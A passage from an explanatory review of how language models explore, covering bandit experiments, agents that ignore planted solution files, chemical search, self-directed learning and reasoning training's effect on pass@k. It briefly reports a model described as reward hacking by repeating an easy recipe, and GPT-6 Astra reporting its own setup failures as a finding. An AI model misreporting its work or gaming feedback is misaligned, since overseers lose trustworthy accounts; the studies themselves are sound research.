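DeepSeek-V3's φ was −0.22 when it answered with just a number and 2.55 when it thought aloud, while DeepSeek-R1's was 3.61. Thinking aloud therefore closed about 70% of the gap between V3 and R1, with no change to V3's weights. In the example with arms A and B, V3's chance of picking the uncertain arm rises from 33% to 86% when it thinks aloud, and R1's is 99%.

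This suggests that much of the apparent benefit of reasoning training comes from having a trace at all. But the comparison isn't controlled. R1 and V3 have different weights, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe how DeepSeek trained either model. V3 is a chat model, and chat models such as Olmo 3 Instruct have often been through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so V3's ability to reason usefully when asked could come partly from such training. No one matched the length of the traces either, so R1 might explore more because it writes more.

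The remaining difference between V3 thinking aloud and R1 also depends on the formula. When the formula includes a term for repeating the last choice, R1 has a higher φ than V3 (3.61 against 2.55). Without that term, the two are about equal (2.01 for R1 and 2.10 for V3). Including the term predicts R1's choices considerably better, which is a good reason to prefer that formula, but the apparent effect of training is not a firm result because it disappears when the term is left out.

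GPT-4o-mini also wrote out its thinking, but its φ rose only to 0.11. Some models evidently don't reason about uncertainty even when given room to reason, and training may explain the difference. A cleaner test would compare base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained versions of one model, each with the reasoning trace on and off, and with similar limits on trace length.

Randomness in the text probably doesn't explain any of these changes, because sampling temperature had no clear effect on the chat models' fitted parameters in either game.

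### When the payoffs drift

The four-armed game is harder because the arms' average rewards change, so a player has to keep checking arms that used to give low rewards. The averages start at 20, 40, 60 and 80, then drift randomly with a gradual pull towards 50. Each model played this game 15 times in each setting.

| Model | φ, less thinking | φ, more thinking | Regret, less thinking | Regret, more thinking |
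|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −8.0 | −10.5 | 3,599 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.1 | −2.8 | 3,686 | 1,504 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.2 | −2.9 | 2,551 | 1,551 |
| o3-mini | −6.6 | −4.2 | 3,064 | 1,804 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.4 | −3.5 | 3,089 | 1,678 |

Thinking cut regret in every pair, by 31% to 59%. The best models reached the human level of 1,509. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched people when it thought aloud, although Zhang and colleagues write that people consistently had the lowest regret. R1's regret was 1,532, not reliably different from V3's 1,678 when V3 thought aloud, so here too most of the improvement came without changing the model.

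People had a φ of 0.88 in this game, while every language model had a negative φ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to explore effectively in a directed way. But a negative φ isn't enough to show this, since UCB also had one in this game despite its uncertainty bonus, probably because it treats drifting payoffs as fixed.

The models may well have made that mistake, since their prompt referred only to "uncertain rewards over time" and didn't state that the averages would change. Zhang and colleagues also tracked how often each player chose the arm with the best average so far. For the language models and UCB, this rate peaked around round 50 and then changed as the old averages went out of date. For people, it stayed fairly steady.

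Changes in φ are more informative than its sign, but GPT-4o-mini's φ has to be read together with its β. Thinking aloud made φ more negative but also halved β, and the product of the two moved from −0.75 to −0.46. GPT-4o-mini's apparent aversion to uncertainty therefore became weaker. The same is true of the other four models, though the fits don't establish that any model sought out uncertain arms.

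### A model that explores too much and too little

The QCARE formula measures how quickly noise fades as a player gains experience. o3-mini's α was above 0.5, which Zhang and colleagues classify as under-exploration. They write that it exploits early leaders too soon and fails to do the necessary directed exploration. Yet by their other formula, o3-mini at high effort had more than twice the human uncertainty bonus.

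The two results are compatible if o3-mini explores deliberately, checking the unfamiliar machine and then staying with the better one. Such a player makes few choices that look random, and any noise fades quickly. QCARE has no term for an uncertainty bonus, so it can represent this strategy only as exploration that fades fast. The cut-off of 0.5, which suits an endless game, is also doubtful here.

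For the other models, QCARE gives more plausible results. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an α near zero, so their choices stayed about as noisy late in the game as at the start. Thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's α from 0.29 to 0.39. This fits the finding that thinking reduces noise, but it doesn't show how the model responds to uncertainty.

### Better exploration or better arithmetic?

If a model miscalculates the averages, its choices will look noisy and it will lose points even if its strategy is sound. Thinking could therefore help just by making the arithmetic more accurate. The 2024 result hints at this, since GPT-4 did better when the arithmetic was done for it.

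In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) test exploration and exploitation separately. To test exploitation, they gave each model a finished record of payoffs from five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the record was long or the top two arms were close. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, was right every time. This suggests that the older models failed in bandits partly because they misread the record.

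In harder puzzles, where the best arm depended on other information shown in that round, such as numbers, accuracy fell as the problems grew. The newer models still generally beat older ones of similar size in the numerical puzzles. In a version with text and irregular payoffs, GPT-5.2 did worse in every setup than linear regression, which picked the best arm 70% of the time.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to suggest a short list of options from a huge set, then had UCB choose among them for 1,000 rounds. In a film recommendation task with a maximum reward of 1 per round, a list of ten films from Mistral-7B earned a total of 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. Suggesting good options is useful, but it draws on what the model learned about films in training. A high score doesn't show that the model could identify which option it had tried least. The models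 tested weren't reasoning models, so the results don't show whether thinking before a choice changes exploration.

Guiomar and colleagues separate gathering evidence from using it, and they vary the amount of thinking. Their game has four buttons that show red or green when pressed. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player makes between 2 and 15 presses and then names the odd one out. Only this answer counts, so presses serve only to gather information. The game randomly blocks some buttons for a round.

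The best strategy is to press whichever available button is most likely to be the odd one. Each button starts with a 25% chance. If the player presses A and sees red, A's chance rises to 37.5%, so the player should press A again. If A shows green, its chance drops to about 6%, and the player should try another button. A preference for unfamiliar buttons would do badly because the best choice is often a button the player has already pressed several times. The game therefore tests well-chosen information-seeking rather than directed exploration as φ measures it.

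To separate sampling from inference, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have answered correctly after seeing the results of each player's actual presses. The sampling loss is the gap between perfect play and this score, and the inference loss is the gap between this score and the player's own. Across eight models, raising the reasoning effort from low to high cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by only 3.0.

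| Player | Sampling loss | Inference loss |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Eight models, high reasoning effort | 5.1 | 2.9 |

The models had less sampling loss than inference loss to begin with. These figures imply that sampling loss fell from about 8.1 points to 5.1, while inference loss fell from about 13.8 to 2.9. But even proportionally, sampling improved only about half as much, and every model still gathered evidence less well than people did.

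Too little thinking during the presses doesn't seem to be the cause. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens while sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision. GPT-5 improved at both sampling and the final decision with more reasoning. With little reasoning, its presses were almost unrelated to the evidence, and the button it pressed after many rounds had about a 25% chance of being the odd one. With more reasoning, that chance rose to 61%, compared with 80% for the button it named at the end. GPT-5 could work out which button was most likely to be odd, but didn't consistently press it while it still had presses left.

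This is a useful check on the large rise in φ in the two-armed bandit. A higher φ means that a model is more attracted to uncertain options, but it doesn't show that the model chooses the most useful moment or option. V3's regret when thinking aloud suggests that it sometimes failed to.

### Newer models

Austin and colleagues used thinking modes for Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the two models that came close to UCB when the arms had meaningless names. The payoffs in that test had no noise, so one pull revealed an arm's payoff and good exploration only required trying all three arms. Misleading names still hurt Qwen's performance with thinking on. Warning the models about the names usually reduced regret when the names were misleading, but tended to raise it when they were accurate. The main experiments had no condition with thinking off, so we can't tell from them how much of the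 good performance came from thinking.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) tests models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol on a more realistic variant of the bandit problem. The player searches 160,000 imaginary proteins for the best one, using 60 noisy measurements. Each measurement can test a new protein or recheck an old one. The models had no tools, and their only memory was the record of requested measurements and readings in each prompt, so the results reflect how each model divides its measurements unaided.

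| Player | Share of measurements spent on re-testing |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |

On this artificial landscape, every model ended with a worse candidate than the scripted rule did. The three models that did the most re-testing rarely misjudged the candidates they measured, but they measured too few. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the rule, but then often chose its final candidate based on a single lucky reading.

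Giving the three models that re-tested heavily a summary of past readings, which had helped GPT-4 in 2024, changed their behavior by at most five percentage points. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing much more. Karim and Keon infer that these models repeated measurements largely because they had run out of promising candidates to name. This can't happen in an ordinary bandit, because the prompt lists every arm.

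## Do reasoning models seek information in open-ended tasks?

Reasoning models usually discover more than ordinary chat models in open-ended tasks, but they often stay close to what they have already tried and overlook useful information they come across. Unlike bandit problems, these tasks usually have too many options to list with their results. A model searching for a better protein or training method must generate its own candidates, and some are worth trying mainly for what they lead to.

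### What a new element makes possible

In the video game *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements in pairs to discover new ones, up to 720 in total. All ten pairs of starting elements produce something, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs in the whole game do (about 1.3%), so random guessing becomes less productive as the player's collection grows.

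*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four language models, each given 500 trials, with data from 29,493 people. The reasoning model o1 discovered 177 elements on average, compared with 42 for people, 35 for GPT-4o, 25 for Llama 3.1 70B and 9 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

To do well, a player has to judge empowerment, the value of an action for what it makes possible later. In this game, "human" leads to 83 other elements and "alien" to only one. The expected empowerment of combining elements A and B is

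E(A + B) = P(A and B combine) × Σ_i P(the result is element i) × E(i)

Suppose a player thinks one pair of elements has a 20% chance of producing "human", which leads to 83 elements, and another pair has a 90% chance of producing "alien", which leads to 1. If an element's value is the number of elements it leads to, the first pair has an expected value of 0.2 × 83 = 16.6 and the second 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The first pair is a much better choice, although it will probably fail.

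Pan and colleagues score uncertainty separately, as √(log T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of trials and t is how often the player has used the element. After 100 trials, an element the player has never used scores 2.1, and one used 20 times scores 0.5. A player who follows this score tries the elements they have used least, much like a directed explorer in a bandit task, without considering what those elements might lead to.

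The researchers then used a regression to predict whether a player would pick an element, based on the element's empowerment, its uncertainty and the trial number. People gave weight to both empowerment and uncertainty. GPT-4o and the two Llama models had empowerment weights near zero and relied mainly on uncertainty, while o1 had higher weights than people on both.

Raising the sampling temperature increased the other models' weight on uncertainty but had no significant effect on their weight on empowerment. They repeated fewer combinations, but most of the new ones they tried failed. Some of the higher uncertainty weight may be randomness, since a model that repeats fewer combinations will use neglected elements more often. Prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step, reflect on past attempts and follow a strategy hint didn't help significantly either. It averaged 43 elements with that prompt.

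### Did o1 explore or remember?

o1 may have already known the recipes, since players have published them online and they could easily be in its training text. The regression can't rule this out, because a model that remembered the recipes would also favor elements that lead to many others. Memory could also explain why about a third of o1's trials produced something new, which is a very high rate for a game in which so few combinations work.

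Memory alone probably doesn't explain o1's advantage, because GPT-4o was likely trained on similar text and still found only 35 elements. But reasoning before each move gives o1 more chances to recall a recipe and check that it has the ingredients, so its advantage could still come from better recall. A fairer test would keep the game's structure but rename the elements and change the recipes.

DeepSeek-R1 gives some evidence of real search. It performed at roughly the human level, and Pan and colleagues could read its thinking traces. On trial 200, R1 went through its inventory and past failures and found that it had never combined "city" with "water". It guessed that the result might be a port or harbor, but wrote, "I don't know if that's in the game's combinations". The combination failed, but at least on that move, R1 was reasoning from the meanings of the words and testing a guess it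 couldn't confirm from memory.

### Do models decide before they process empowerment?

Pan and colleagues attribute the weaker models' results to the order in which a network processes information. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split a layer's activity into many units, few of which are active at once, on the layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They then looked for the units most closely related to uncertainty and empowerment. The strongest correlation with uncertainty was 0.73, in layer 2, and the strongest with empowerment was 0.55, in layer 72. The unit that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues conclude that the model "thinks too fast", settling on a choice before it has processed empowerment.

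This evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A language model runs through all its layers before it produces a token, so a signal in layer 1 that predicts the choice isn't necessarily the decision. An early layer could represent how often an element appears in the history, which would be related to both uncertainty and the model's habits. Estimating empowerment requires knowing what the element means and what it might combine with, so it's unsurprising that empowerment appears in later layers.

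Pan and colleagues also switched off individual units. Removing the empowerment unit lowered the model's already small weight on empowerment, so that unit affects its choices. Removing the uncertainty unit made most of the model's moves invalid. This shows that the unit matters for playing at all, but not that it causes the model to decide too early. The researchers say the underlying cause is unclear.

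Their account suggests why a thinking trace could help. When a model writes "city could lead to many buildings", it turns the result of its late layers into text, which its early layers can use when it produces the next token. No one has tested this explanation in o1, whose weights are private.

### Agents that see the answer and carry on

An agent has to notice useful information as well as find it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) call this environmental curiosity and define it as recognizing and investigating unexpected but relevant observations. To measure it, they put complete solutions in the agents' environments and counted how often agents saw them and how often they used them.

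They did this on three benchmarks. Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks, SWE-Bench Verified has real software bugs to fix, and AppWorld has everyday jobs such as managing emails and calendars. In the first two, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command with the help text "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers counted a solution as used if the agent's commands referred to it, for example by opening the file. The ranges below cover three models, all of which can reason before acting.

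| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | 6% or less |

The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld. The help page appeared in 97.5% of its attempts, but the model called the command in only 0.5%. It completed only about 40% of the unmodified tasks, so it had a lot of room to improve.

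Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents passed over the solution file because they thought using it would be cheating or suspected a trap. They had another model read what agents wrote just after seeing a solution they didn't use. In most cases the agent never mentioned the solution, and the model found no case in which an agent rejected it as suspicious. A written trace may leave out what influenced a model, but agents used the solution much more often when it was in the user's prompt or their own first reasoning step. So they could evidently use the information, but usually failed to react when it turned up unexpectedly.

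More reasoning led agents to use the solutions they came across more often on two of the three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its chance of using a solution it had seen from 18% to 46%. On SWE-Bench, the share of all attempts that used the solution rose from under 1% to 17%, but use stayed near zero on AppWorld. Telling agents to explore before acting raised task success by about 3 points on average. The instruction that worked best on Terminal-Bench was to investigate every file they discovered before continuing.

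In contrast, agents used discovered solutions less often when they had a file editor as well as the command line, perhaps because they went straight to editing. But the editor raised their success rate on both the modified and the original tasks. Engländer and colleagues write that the most curious configurations also perform best on the original benchmarks. That holds for their prompts but not for the editor, since a familiar routine can be efficient even if it makes an agent less likely to notice something unexpected.

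Training data mattered too. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on different tasks and tested them on AppWorld.

| Fine-tuning data | Used the solution | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: AppWorld tasks | 3.7% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Broader: terminal tasks | 6.3% | 34.5% | 69.0% |

The narrow training produced a better first attempt but less variety across attempts. But training on similar tasks doesn't always reduce curiosity. On SWE-Bench, a model fine-tuned on software bugs used the solution in 21% of attempts, compared with 15% for a model fine-tuned on terminal tasks. Three efforts to teach curiosity by fine-tuning, including one in which files disappeared and reappeared partway through a task, did not make agents use solutions more often.

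We can't tell from the study whether instruction tuning or reasoning training suppressed a curiosity that base models had. Engländer and colleagues point out that base models can't operate as agents, so no one can yet run the same test on them.

### Intending to explore a chemical space

A model can also try to explore and fail. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, small budgets to search seven datasets of real measurements on proteins, reactions and materials. In one dataset, the models could measure 100 of about 159,000 protein variants, in ten rounds of ten, and saw each round's results before choosing the next batch.

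To classify the choices, the researchers fitted a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This statistical model predicts the value of each untested candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. They then gave each player a value score and an uncertainty score, which measure how strongly the player favored candidates with high predicted values and candidates with high uncertainty. This is similar to fitting β and φ to bandit choices.

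The language models tended to avoid uncertainty. With reasoning on, they had lower uncertainty scores than every statistical method that predicts values, including one that always picks the highest prediction. With reasoning off, their scores were similar to or below those of directed evolution, which randomly changes one part of the best candidate so far. These scores use the Gaussian process's uncertainty, so a language model whose predictions about the chemistry differ might still be exploring by its own estimate.

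A second measure doesn't have that problem. It counts how many components differ between a new candidate and the ones the player has already tested, so a protein variant that changes one of four positions has a distance of 1. By this measure, models with reasoning on stayed even closer to their past candidates than models with reasoning off. The claim that reasoning strengthened the bias against exploring depends on this result, because reasoning doesn't seem to have lowered the uncertainty score.

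Akke and colleagues attribute the bias to what they call context-stickiness, a tendency to choose candidates near those already in the prompt. That would explain why more reasoning doesn't help, since a model that reviews the best results so far will naturally suggest variations on them. Stubborn prior beliefs don't seem to be the cause. The researchers estimated the models' beliefs from their traces and choices, and found that the models updated too much on new data, most of all after the first batch.

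The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their traces. Another model scored how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared these scores with three measures of the batch of candidates that followed. Stronger intentions weren't associated with rarer or more distant candidates, and were only weakly associated with wider coverage of the space. The models seem to have trouble finding informative candidates, even when they intend to explore. Instructing them to explore more didn't change any of the three measures.

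Giving the language models a tool had a larger effect. The tool fitted the statistical model to the data and recommended candidates using a rule the language model chose, such as UCB. With the tool, the language models' uncertainty scores rose about halfway to those of methods that take uncertainty into account, and their stated intentions began to match their batches. When the researchers also removed past results from the prompt, so the language models could learn from them only through the tool, the uncertainty score reached about the level of Thompson sampling.

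Removing the history is an intervention, so it is better evidence for context-stickiness than the correlations. But it also leaves the model more dependent on the tool, which can itself pick uncertain candidates. Neither change reliably improved results. On some datasets, staying close to a good candidate is a sound strategy, so a model that explores more can do worse.

This differs from the two-armed bandit, where thinking made models choose the uncertain arm more often. With two arms, the less familiar one is easy to spot. Among 159,000 proteins, the most uncertain candidates are mostly missing from the prompt's list of results, so the model has to think of them itself, as Karim and Keon's models had to.

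### Choosing what to learn

In all these studies the researchers chose the goal, but Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the player choose it in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. Each of six potions had a secret recipe of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 trials, the player picked a potion, guessed its recipe and learned whether the guess was right. After the last trial, the player took a surprise test on all six recipes and two related potions.

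The 175 human participants spread their choices widely. They brewed the right potion in 40% of trials and got 64% right when tested on the six recipes. GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and Qwen3-32B scored higher than people during the learning phase but lower on the test. They had mostly found an easy recipe and kept brewing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also preferred easy potions but did poorly throughout. Unlike the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro explored the potions about as broadly as people did, and it got nearly every recipe right on the test.

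Molinaro and colleagues describe repeating a solved recipe as reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited an easy source of positive feedback. The term seems harsh because nobody had told the models to learn every recipe or warned them about the test. But people had no extra incentive either, and most still chose to learn more. The result is better read as a difference in default behavior than as a limit on the models' ability.

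Asking the models to reason step by step had a small effect. GPT-5 and Qwen mostly chose the same kinds of goals as before, though their scores dropped less between learning and the test. Gemini repeated itself less and cycled through the potions more. The overall pattern also held when the researchers replaced the potions and ingredients with invented words, so familiarity with potion games probably doesn't explain it.

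### Frontier models with an experimental budget

Newer models are much better at using experiments to solve a given problem. The clearest evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a set of eight machine-learning research tasks. The tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each run has 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and the model sees a score for each solution it submits.

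The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how quickly a model and an expert reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach their final score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. At least two experts attempted each task, and the model is compared with the best attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

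The multiplier measures results, so it can't show directly how much a model explored. A model whose first idea matched the expert's final score after four hours would get a multiplier of 10, even if it learned nothing from its experiments. Good predictions also reduce the need to experiment, and Jaffe and Sherburn found that newer models predict experimental results more accurately.

Their other results do suggest that newer models are better at continuing to search. Older models such as o1 mostly adjusted the settings of their first working solution. 21% of GPT-5's runs improved the test score of their chosen solution after the first 30 hours, compared with 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs.

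More thinking also seems to help. Claude Opus 5.0 used experiments more efficiently as its reasoning effort increased. In one version, the researchers made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment finished. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment. Its efficiency rose by an estimated 38%, though the 95% interval runs from a 14% loss to a 118% gain.

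Models were still worse than the experts at telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Repeating a run is also a way to seek information, although it adds no new idea.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found no component that was new to the literature. Most solutions were existing recipes or combinations of known parts. The experts didn't invent anything either, and 72% of their solutions combined known parts. People and models can therefore both do well on these tasks without a new idea.

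Models have also become better at exploring unfamiliar environments. In OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests the ability to explore and solve unfamiliar interactive environments. He also describes the model as more efficient at learning how to do this.

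### Why strong experimenters still fail at research work

Epoch AI, a research group, got less impressive results when it tested models on its own work. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

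In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Briefly checking the failed runs or rerunning the experiment with a higher limit would have revealed the mistake.

A second round in November included newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again found that none of the six models met the employee standard. On research tasks, they mostly reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

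These results are compatible with TasteVal's because the tests differ in the feedback they provide and the standard they set. TasteVal supplies the problem and returns a reliable score after each submission, so a model can easily recognize a weak first attempt. In Epoch's research tasks, the model must decide what would count as a good result, and if it misjudges its first attempt, it has no score to reveal the mistake. A model can also beat an expert's compute efficiency on TasteVal with an imperfect solution, whereas Epoch would send back a report that contained one serious error.

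Jaffe and Sherburn's data support this explanation. On four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method and withheld the scores, so the models had to build their own tests to work out whether an experiment had succeeded. Both models lost more than half their measured efficiency, with Opus 5.0's multiplier falling from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the comparison with experts was unfair to the models because the experts could see their scores.

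## Does reasoning training narrow what a model tries?

Reasoning training usually makes a model's attempts at a problem more alike. The trained model is right far more often on its first try, but in several experiments the base model solved at least as many problems when both had hundreds of tries. Researchers disagree about how much of this narrowing is a real loss.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments, scores each attempt at a problem against the average for a group of attempts at that problem. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a geometry problem, six with algebra and two with a diagram, and only the algebra attempts succeed. Each algebra attempt then scores +0.58 and each diagram attempt −1.73, so the update makes the model more likely to use algebra and less likely to use a diagram.

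If algebra works and its probability rises from 75% to 85%, policy entropy, the sum of −p log p over the options, falls from 0.56 to 0.42. If the diagram had worked instead, a change of the same size would have lowered algebra's probability to 65% and raised entropy to 0.65. Rewarding an approach therefore concentrates the model's choices if the model already favored it, and spreads them out if the approach was rare.

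Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive this in general form. The change in entropy depends on the covariance between an action's probability and how strongly training pushes it up or down. They measured this covariance during training and found it mostly positive, so entropy kept falling. The covariance was presumably positive because a model's most likely steps are usually also its better ones.

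The fall in entropy can also eventually stop the model from learning. As attempts become more alike, their scores differ less, and *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) notes that GRPO then has little to compare and training stalls. Verma recorded a similar fall in a search agent's entropy, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

### Trading entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. The relation between the test score R and the entropy H closely followed

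R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. With made-up values of a = 10 and b = 60, the score is 33 at an entropy of 1, 44 at 0.5 and 50 at zero. Once the entropy is gone, the score can't rise any further, so the ceiling is b − a. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

The close fit between score and entropy doesn't show that losing entropy causes the improvement, because both change steadily during a run. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to conflicting findings on this question. The ceiling isn't fixed either, since Cui and colleagues raised it by restraining updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page of documentation for the training software, one version of this method kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did,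 once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. A plain bonus for high entropy didn't work, so where the randomness occurs seems to matter.

### Counting solved problems

The usual test of whether training has narrowed a model is pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

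Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem, and a trained model has a 90% chance on each of 80% of the problems but never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 72% |
| 8 | 34% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 64 | 96% | 80% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. The base model solves more problems at least once when given 32 or more attempts at each, but this helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt, such as running tests on a program. Because each attempt is made without information from the others, pass@k measures what random sampling can reach rather than information-seeking.

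### Where base models overtake

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossing in real models. For mathematics, the researchers took Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and compared them with versions that other developers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. They sampled 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the harder ones.

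The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results were similar for code and for problems with images, although the starting models in those tests were already instruction-tuned or distilled (fine-tuned on another model's answers).

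Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| GRPO steps | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
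| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled first-attempt accuracy on new problems and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised that accuracy by another 3.2 points but lowered coverage by 4.4, and most of their benefit was on problems the model had trained on. These losses in coverage are small, which fits the finding that Olmo 3's RL-Zero models kept most of their base model's variety. The losses also depend on the algorithm. Three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried produced models that scored slightly above the base model on new problems at 256 attempts, so their claim that base models "consistently surpass" the trained ones is too strong.

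They also argue that the base models could already produce all the trained models' solutions. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, a math competition, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. In a sample of coding problems, however, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed.

Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better but still fell behind the base model at large k.

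Distillation had the opposite effect on coverage. A Qwen model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k. But fine-tuning on thinking traces removed most of the variety in Olmo 3 Think's answers, so coverage can apparently rise while variety falls. A model whose answers look alike may still solve more problems if its one approach is good enough.

### Lucky guesses and cut-off answers

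A model that makes many attempts is also more likely to get a correct answer by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the correct one.

Yue and colleagues were aware of this and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had at least one for five of six problems, excluding an ambiguous case.

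Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning as well as the answers on a larger scale. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judge every solution several times, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, as before. By the stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is better evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended.

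The trained model had no such lead on Minerva, and only a small one on two easier benchmarks. The judge could also be mistaken, perhaps most often about a base model's untidy working. Even so, lucky guesses probably explain a good part of the crossing on AIME, though they can't explain the crossing in code, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

The reward in this kind of training doesn't check reasoning either. Wen and colleagues argue that it still favors sound reasoning, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. But late in their training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

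Token limits are another problem, because base models tend to ramble and a limit cuts off more of their answers. This lowers the base model's score at every k, which can hide a lead it would have had at 256 attempts or give the trained model a false lead at one attempt. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns of both errors. It also requires stronger evidence of a crossover than two curves crossing on a graph. The trained model must be significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger k, on the same problems.

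### Does longer training reverse the loss?

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training they studied ended too early. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first exploits what the model does well, which may narrow its range, and then widens that range if it continues for long enough.

*Ring-Zero* (2026) also reports two stages, but in the reverse order. During reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter base model, pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while first-attempt accuracy kept climbing. Yue and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost coverage on their competition problems as training went on. These runs differ in model, data and length, so there may be no general rule about when coverage changes.

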